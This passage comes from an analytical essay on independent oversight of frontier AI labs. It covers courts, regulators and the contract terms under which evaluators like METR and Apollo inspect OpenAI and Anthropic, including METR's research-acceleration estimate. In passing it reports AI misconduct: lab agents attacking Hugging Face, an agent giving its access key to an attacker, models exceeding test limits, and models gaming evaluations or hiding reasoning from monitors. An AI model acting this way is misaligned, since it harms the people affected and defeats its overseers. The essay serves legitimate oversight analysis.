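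Even if OpenAI's explanation was correct, the incident exposed a weakness in this kind of inspection. The inspectors kept their work on computers run by the company they were inspecting. An evaluator investigating a dangerous model could lose evidence in the same way, or might worry that the lab was watching the searches. Backups outside the lab's control could reduce the risk of losing evidence, but they would contain some of the lab's secrets.

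The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT conversations, to see how often the model reproduced their work. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million chat logs after removing information that identified users. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang refused to reconsider, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order. The judges thought that even conversations without newspaper content could matter to OpenAI's fair use defense. They considered the sampling, the removal of identifying details and the protective order sufficient to protect users.

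Privacy is still limited, because people can reveal who they are in a conversation without giving a name. But the dispute also shows how much a court can obtain. OpenAI had to give its opponents, though not the public, millions of records that it considered private and irrelevant.

Courts are less suited to regular oversight. A judge can order disclosure only of evidence relevant to the claims in the case, so the Times could examine how OpenAI used its articles but could not demand tests for biological weapons. Somebody must also have grounds to sue, which often means waiting until harm has occurred. If the parties settle, the experts' findings may stay secret permanently. If the case reaches a decision, the public has a stronger claim to see the evidence the judge relied on, although the judge can still seal parts of it.

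### Resident bank examiners

Bank supervision is a better model for continuous access. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks and has examiners working full-time at the largest ones. They can read internal records, question staff and follow a problem over several years. An AI regulator with similar powers could track changes in a lab's use of internal agents, whereas a quarterly summary would give it only the lab's conclusions.

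Bank examination reports, ratings and related correspondence are "confidential supervisory information". They belong to the regulator, even when the bank has a copy, and the bank generally may not publish them without permission. A bank therefore can't advertise only its good ratings. The same rule would stop a lab from publishing only the favorable parts of an official evaluation, but it would also stop a lab from quoting the regulator's criticism when it wanted to admit a problem.

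The main argument for secrecy in banking is that news of a weakness can make depositors withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. AI labs have no depositors, but news of a flaw in a model's safeguards could help people exploit it. That is a good reason to delay publication until the lab has fixed the flaw, but it doesn't apply to a finding that a lab tested its model too little.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the risk of relying on confidential supervision alone. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, and most depositors could not know this. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on those they did identify. It published the review, along with many of the confidential documents, about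 seven weeks after the failure. A regulator could likewise publish its files on a lab after a serious accident, but by then it would be too late for anyone to use them to avoid the accident.

Examiners who work beside the people they supervise can also adopt their views, a problem known as regulatory capture. In 2009, David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, studied supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and found that its staff were too deferential to the banks they supervised. Regulators can reduce this risk by rotating examiners, but that may be harder in AI, where there are few labs to rotate between and a capable examiner could probably earn much more by joining one.

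### Expertise, leaks and trust

The EU's AI Office has about 125 staff, and model developers are only part of its work. In July the EU announced 38 additional people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Benifei thinks the office's staffing is nowhere near sufficient. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told AFP that it needed far more people and technical expertise. A right to inspect model weights is of little use to an office that can't run the model or interpret the results. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. It can also hire outside experts, but it must compete with the labs for them.

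Villasenor's warning that hackers would target a government database applies to the AI Office too. When journalists asked the Commission in the spring how it would protect access to the latest models, its spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no details, according to The Decoder.

The OCC, a US bank regulator, disclosed in 2025 that hackers had read emails containing sensitive information about the condition of the banks it supervised. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly then sent it less information electronically. A leak can therefore reduce what a regulator learns later, even if the law still entitles it to everything. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most valuable material at the lab and leaving it there, but they would then depend on the lab's computers, as the newspapers' experts did.

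Better security would not help the public judge whether the system works. The Commission's spokesman said that the AI Act had already made developers give regulators information, but declined to say what it was. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the AI Office found a serious problem, accepted a poor explanation or had not yet read the answers. The office could publish how many requests each lab had answered on time, how many incidents had affected the EU and whether it considered the labs' responses adequate. Publishing this would probably embarrass some labs, which Article 78 does not protect against, but it would not reveal any training methods.

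## Contracts that govern outside evaluators

Unlike a regulator, whose right to inspect a lab comes from a statute, an outside evaluator has only a contract, and the lab has to agree to every term. OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4. In 2026, evaluators began working inside the labs' offices, where they could see far more, and they and the labs began to argue over what the evaluators could publish.

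### How the terms affect a report

The scope of a contract sets which questions, models and dates an evaluator may examine. Under a November agreement with OpenAI, the safety research organization Apollo Research can examine only agreed claims about particular models in particular periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If Apollo finds that a model disabled its monitoring, readers have reason to worry about every model that OpenAI trained the same way, but they learn little about the models and months outside the scope if it finds nothing. A lab may already know which of its models behave worst, and could exclude them if it sets the scope.

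Access to the model affects how much an evaluator can explain. METR (2026) reported that for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. With the safeguards off, an evaluator can measure what the model could do for a user who got past them. The chain of thought may show that a model behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested. Some evaluators also get checkpoints, which are copies of a model that the lab saved during training, and can use them to find when a bad habit appeared.

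Documents contain what the lab chose to write down, so evaluators also want to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If the lab picks the employees, the evaluator will mostly meet people the lab trusts to represent it, and even a worried engineer may keep quiet if a manager sits in.

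A lab can also require evaluators to use its own laptops and leave them in the building. This makes it harder to carry secrets out, but it may also let the lab see what the evaluators search for. Any fault they find is still real, but readers have less reason to be confident that they would have found one the lab was trying to hide.

The confidentiality clause can matter more than a contract's other terms. Reuters, which saw one such contract, reports that some contracts can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a lab is confidential, so such a clause gives the lab close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes. A narrower clause lists what the lab may remove, such as customer data, or forbids it to remove findings merely because they are unfavorable.

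An evaluator can enforce these limits in public only if it has the right to disclose redactions. Suppose a report concludes that a lab's monitoring works well, but the lab has removed a paragraph about an attack that the monitoring missed. An evaluator with this right can warn readers that the lab removed evidence against the conclusion. If the evaluator lacks this right, readers can't tell the redacted report from a complete one, so they have reason to distrust even complete reports.

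Sometimes an evaluator can read the passages a lab has redacted and vouch for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust.

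Payment gives an evaluator another reason to please a lab. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier labs. But it accepts large amounts of free use of the labs' models. METR could probably pay for much of this itself, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*. But only a lab can give it access to that lab's unreleased models or internal records.

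### METR's terms before the autumn

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what nonpublic information METR could release. METR wrote the public report from what remained.

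The companies had no right to approve that report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this arrangement an improvement on earlier contracts that had required it to submit certain reports for approval.

But METR also let any company leave silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the use of its nonpublic information. Readers could see that four companies had finished, but not whether a fifth had started and withdrawn after seeing its results. If the companies with the most alarming evidence are the most likely to leave, such a report will make the industry look safer than it is. That probably matters little for a report that kept four of the largest developers, but the option to leave also gave those that stayed more leverage. A company that disliked a sentence in its private report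 could still withdraw, and METR had to consider that when it argued over redactions.

METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

The better publication terms didn't carry over to METR's next project with OpenAI, its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

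In August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported on the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned to give the researchers two days on its premises but eventually gave them six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out missing data, so a two-day inquiry would have relied on a record with unexplained gaps. The inquiry covered a single week in July, and the researchers could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

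OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from that report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that the report left out nothing else important to their conclusions. The edits to emphasis are harder to assess than the redactions, because a finding moved from the first page to the tenth would still be in the report, but fewer people would read it.

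From July 21 to August 11, OpenAI gave the same two organizations deeper access in a pilot that tested its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page private report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

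OpenAI had good reason to withhold details of the weaknesses until it had fixed them. That doesn't explain the ban on disclosing redactions, since a sentence such as "OpenAI removed two technical details" would not help anyone evade the system.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's tiers

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI labs and letting them publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". It added that labs and evaluators should agree on scope and access beforehand and disclose conflicts of interest, and that labs should still be able to protect sensitive information. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary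 one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

The same month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. The last demand went beyond what Amodei and OpenAI had offered on publication, because an evaluator with an absolute right to publish could still lose its access after releasing a damaging report.

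The private negotiations did not match the public statements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters anonymously that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe "all of" its discussions, which leaves open that it described some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Its recent contracts had been stricter. OpenAI had approved METR's post in June, and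 the summer pilot had barred evaluators from disclosing redactions on their own.

METR sets out its principles for this work in "Our approach to working with AI companies". On October 14 it also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported. It did not ask labs to give up redactions altogether. For experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

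Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That encouragement may matter as much as the laptops, because employees who aren't sure what they can share usually say less. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can dispute those redactions publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

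METR is in the third and highest tier of evaluators. Those in the second tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the first, lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but it is still working out an arrangement with the company.

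| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Hugging Face inquiry (August) | OpenAI pilot (July 21 to August 11) | Anthropic's tiers (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Six METR staff in the third tier, SecureBio in the first |
| Scope | Risks from agents used inside four companies | One week of the agents' activity | OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents | Third tier: models, risks, incidents and safety practices. First tier: narrow questions |
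| Access | Most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, nonpublic information | Transcripts, but not the main model | Internal code and documents, some technical staff | Third tier: roughly what Anthropic's risk staff have, except customer data, legally privileged material and architecture |
| Premises and devices | METR was not embedded | Six days at OpenAI | At OpenAI, with escorts and OpenAI's devices | Third tier: Anthropic's offices and laptops |
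| Company's control over the public text | No veto, but each company approved the use of its nonpublic information | OpenAI commented on the text and redacted nonpublic information | Broad summary only, which OpenAI could redact | First tier: approval. Second and third: limited redactions |
| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and METR noted those it judged highly relevant | Yes, at least in general terms | No | Second and third tiers: yes, and evaluators can dispute them |

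Until October, METR could get deep access or strong publication rights, but not both. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, it kept control of the public text but saw mostly what the companies sent it. In the pilot, it saw OpenAI's code but could publish little about it. Its agreement with Anthropic is the first of the four to provide both deep access and strong publication rights.

The exclusion of architecture is the largest gap in that agreement. Reuters lists architecture among the things METR may not see, whereas according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic may redact "certain model architecture details". If METR could see a design, it could warn that the design made the model harder to monitor, even if it couldn't publish the design itself. Otherwise, it has to infer this from other evidence. METR would probably notice if a model stopped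 reasoning in text, but it could more easily miss a change that kept the text while moving some of the important reasoning out of it.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

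Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumors, and the right to report a refusal makes it much less harmful than a simple ban. But an engineer may still hesitate to mention the gap, knowing that Apollo might have to ask OpenAI to confirm it.

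METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, using checkpoints and monitoring records. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

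ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the research lab Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, with access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal calculations, will help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behavior. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do useful safety work, but it would be a mistake to count it as an independent check on OpenAI.

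These agreements do not provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. Employees can do both without asking. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

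OpenAI comes closer to keeping its other promise, "editorial independence". Apollo controls its conclusions and can tell readers how redactions affect them, which METR and Redwood could not do in the pilot. But OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, in which case readers have to trust Apollo.

Anthropic's terms for METR largely meet Amodei's pledge, since METR can publish its findings without approval and dispute redactions. Anthropic has not given SecureBio these rights. If a new evaluator misunderstands Anthropic's systems, Anthropic could handle that by reading a draft and publishing a reply. Anthropic also decides when an evaluator moves up a tier, which gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable while its reports still need approval.

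OpenAI presented its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy the accord, but the accord is easy to satisfy because it is one page long and does not define an independent evaluation.

### Leaks through evaluators

The labs worry that evaluators' staff will take trade secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable because an evaluator, like a researcher who changes jobs, can do this without copying a file.

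According to Reuters, labs and evaluators have discussed two safeguards: having lab employees watch evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Observers may prevent copying, but they are likely to make interviews less frank. Applying the restriction on other work to whole organizations would do harm, because few have the necessary experience and the public benefits when one evaluator knows several labs. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the labs evidently did not insist on restricting whole organizations. A restriction on individuals seems more reasonable. Neither safeguard would stop an evaluator from taking a job at a rival lab six months later. A waiting period might be better for that.

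METR already separates its projects internally, as it explained in February (METR, 2026). Only researchers who work on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and colleagues refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR trains staff with mock questions and warns them about less obvious leaks. For example, saying that METR has no access to one lab's model can help someone guess whose model it does have.

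These rules have not prevented security failures. METR (2026) described two in August. In one, from March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material had put an application on a personal cloud server, where a flaw silently disabled the login. An attacker asked an AI agent on the server for its access key, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use so much computing that the heavy traffic didn't look unusual.

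In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer left unpublished evaluation data accessible. METR had accidentally included in that data some outputs from models in its sensitive category, which covers private models and hidden chains of thought. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it or read any nonpublic data. It has since separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired a security lead.

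The stolen key worked only on public models, and METR believes no architecture or training information was exposed in either case. Still, an evaluator that makes such mistakes can't expect a lab to send it a detailed training recipe. The incidents are a good reason to keep sensitive files on the lab's premises, but not to control what METR publishes.

Evaluators can also lose control of the models they test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. A lab therefore has reason to set safety conditions for an evaluator's experiments, particularly when the lab has lowered a model's safeguards.

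### Dependence on continued access

METR has been unusually open about how its dependence on the labs affects its work. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it admitted that it needs good relationships with the companies, offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. A careful researcher might omit such claims anyway, but the comparisons would have been useful to the public, and the labs had the most to lose from them.

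METR and Redwood made a similar admission about the Hugging Face inquiry. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They had some reason to worry, because the public would learn less if a harsh report led every lab to refuse the next inquiry.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even without threatening anyone, a lab can choose a friendlier evaluator next time, and nobody outside the lab would know why.

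Contracts can address leaks more easily than they can protect an evaluator's freedom to publish. A lab can keep files on its premises, exclude what an evaluator doesn't need, and sue someone who takes a secret to a rival. A publication clause gives an evaluator much less protection, because a lab can comply with it and then decline to sign another agreement. The labs' public pledges help a little, since Anthropic would have to explain why METR's six employees were no longer on site if they left. A fixed term of several years, with a duty to publish the reasons for ending it early, would help more.

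## The METR assessment of research speed at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and by how much. The project was separate from the embedded team whose terms Anthropic announced in October, and it gave Anthropic more power over the published text. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

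METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and published a much thinner version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. The main conclusions about risk are intact in the published version, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why the speed matters

If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, each generation can speed up development of the next. A lab might then have a dangerous model before it has tests or safeguards for that model.

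Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can reach it either by building a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by observing or expecting two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. The second route counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend, if continued, seems likely to bring even more acceleration. The difference between a speed-up of 1.3 times and one of 2 times therefore matters a great deal.

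Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers may write code twice as fast but still wait just as long for experiments to finish, and the easiest ideas may already have been found. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, METR thought a clear overall acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on growing amounts of compute.

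### What METR had access to

The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyze the data.

According to METR's own list, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, it could see test scores for unreleased models, the compute used in training, and records of how efficiently Anthropic's methods turned compute into capability. It also saw headcounts, figures on code output for the whole company and some research teams, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and forecasts for future models. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share even with METR.

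Two Anthropic researchers collected data for the project, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. Without them, METR would probably have misread some of the records, but it relied on employees of the company it was assessing to find and explain the evidence.

### The estimates

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

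The interval doesn't cover every possible source of error in the calculation. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Including models from all developers lowered the result to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier results were understated, Anthropic has probably accelerated by less than 1.9 times.

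METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger. However, the index has sometimes understated how much new models changed in practice.

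The unreleased models made a large difference to METR's figure. It is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three of them as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. The additional scores make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed, which Mowshowitz thinks someone who saw only the released models could argue.

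METR is less certain about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Anthropic's compute may have kept growing as quickly as before, but that would explain only the old rate of progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That could still meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires AI to account for only a substantial part of the doubling.

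Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, data or compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

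### The twelvefold claim

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what employees had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours waiting for experiments, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the same work takes about 22 hours instead of 40. That is about 1.8 times as fast overall, even if she estimated the coding speedup correctly.

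People may also count work they would not otherwise have bothered to do. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of 3x, but median increases in the value of their work of 1.4x to 2x. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be as happy to keep using AI as to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in one hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely. The newer model may be much better than Mythos, but a twelvefold gain would still be extraordinary by this definition.

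### What readers can check

METR gives readers a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. The main gaps are these:

| Subject | What METR published | What readers still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | The 1.9 estimate, its interval and the results of other analyses | The unreleased models, which they would need to repeat the tests, and some more detailed estimates |
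| Causes | That compute growth did not speed up, and a guess of about 80% for AI's share | Enough evidence to derive the 80% themselves |
| Obstacles to further progress | That METR saw no significant ones for the next 12 months | The analysis behind that finding |
| Future models | That Anthropic had shared forecasts | The forecasts |
| METR's access | A summary of the kinds of data | The detailed description |

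Readers can check the reasoning about the benchmark trend, and they can test unreleased models if Anthropic later sells them. They mostly have to trust METR's conclusions about how much of the speed-up is due to AI and about the absence of obstacles. These conclusions matter most for the future, because the speed-up may fade if it came mainly from a one-time improvement but may continue if it came from AI that keeps getting better at research.

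Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public version. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff still disagreed after seeing all of it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR reported internal disagreements and uncertainty but believed the rate had doubled. Most, but not all, of those who worked on the project shared that view. An outsider can't tell whether the others thought the speed-up was smaller or larger.

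The conclusion is somewhat more convincing because METR had expected obstacles. A team that had predicted a doubling might have been too quick to conclude that one had happened.

### McCandlish's defense of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR on the day it published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic had let METR reach them independently. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the cause of the speed-up was commercially sensitive. Revealing it, he said, "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it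 was still weighing the pros and cons.

METR described the drawback in similar terms but seemed less comfortable with it, writing that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

McCandlish's argument is strong for the details of Anthropic's methods. If METR had explained which training changes the AI agents found, or how Anthropic organized them, competitors could have copied the speed-up and the risk that comes with it. The argument is weaker for the size of the effect. Anthropic let METR publish that AI use had probably contributed most of a doubling, so rivals already know that internal research agents are worth a large investment. It is unclear how much more they would gain from seeing how METR arrived at 80%, for example. Some of those calculations may reveal where the gains came from, but others may not.

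The argument also applies only to people who might pass the information to a rival. A regulator could read the full 100 pages in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the subject. Anthropic could also invite a second evaluator to examine the same evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR and any points of disagreement. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would no longer depend on the judgment of one team whose members disagreed about the evidence.

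### Did criticism survive?

Anthropic's willingness to publish the main finding doesn't show much about how it would handle bad news. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be glad to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. Criticism of its own safety report is a better test of whether it would accept bad news.

METR published such criticism the same day in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for accelerated research. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by ETV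 Bharat.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

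The public sentence was accurate if the estimate was right, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Trade secrecy doesn't seem to explain the difference. Anthropic let METR publish the 1.97 in November, so the number can't have been very sensitive, and "close to 2" would have revealed even less in August. METR could not have known about the discrepancy without access to the private version.

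METR had already published criticism of Anthropic's work on this subject in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected to the small sample and poorly framed questions in a staff survey, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. The February report also relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, but METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

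Anthropic therefore lets METR say publicly that Anthropic's reports are badly argued or misleadingly phrased. It is less clear whether METR can always show why, and outsiders cannot know about criticisms that METR decided not to make.

According to Zinner, most of the relevant people at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues at METR did the assessment, read the finished work and thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. Different dates may partly explain the disagreement, since the assessment describes the pace of research in October.

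Anthropic changed its position soon afterward. In a stock market filing on November 2, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It didn't say which future models or how much acceleration it expected. Its forecasts were among the evidence METR couldn't share, so readers can't judge the reasons for the decision. METR may have influenced Anthropic, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

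McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic, its position on the threshold, and new safety measures. On November 12, Zinner described further reports from Anthropic as still planned.

### Which measures could labs publish?

Anthropic admitted in the November 2 filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. Outsiders who see only released models would notice even later. In October, METR proposed broad questions about accelerated research that it thinks the public needs to understand, including how fast capabilities are improving. A lab could answer many of them without describing its methods.

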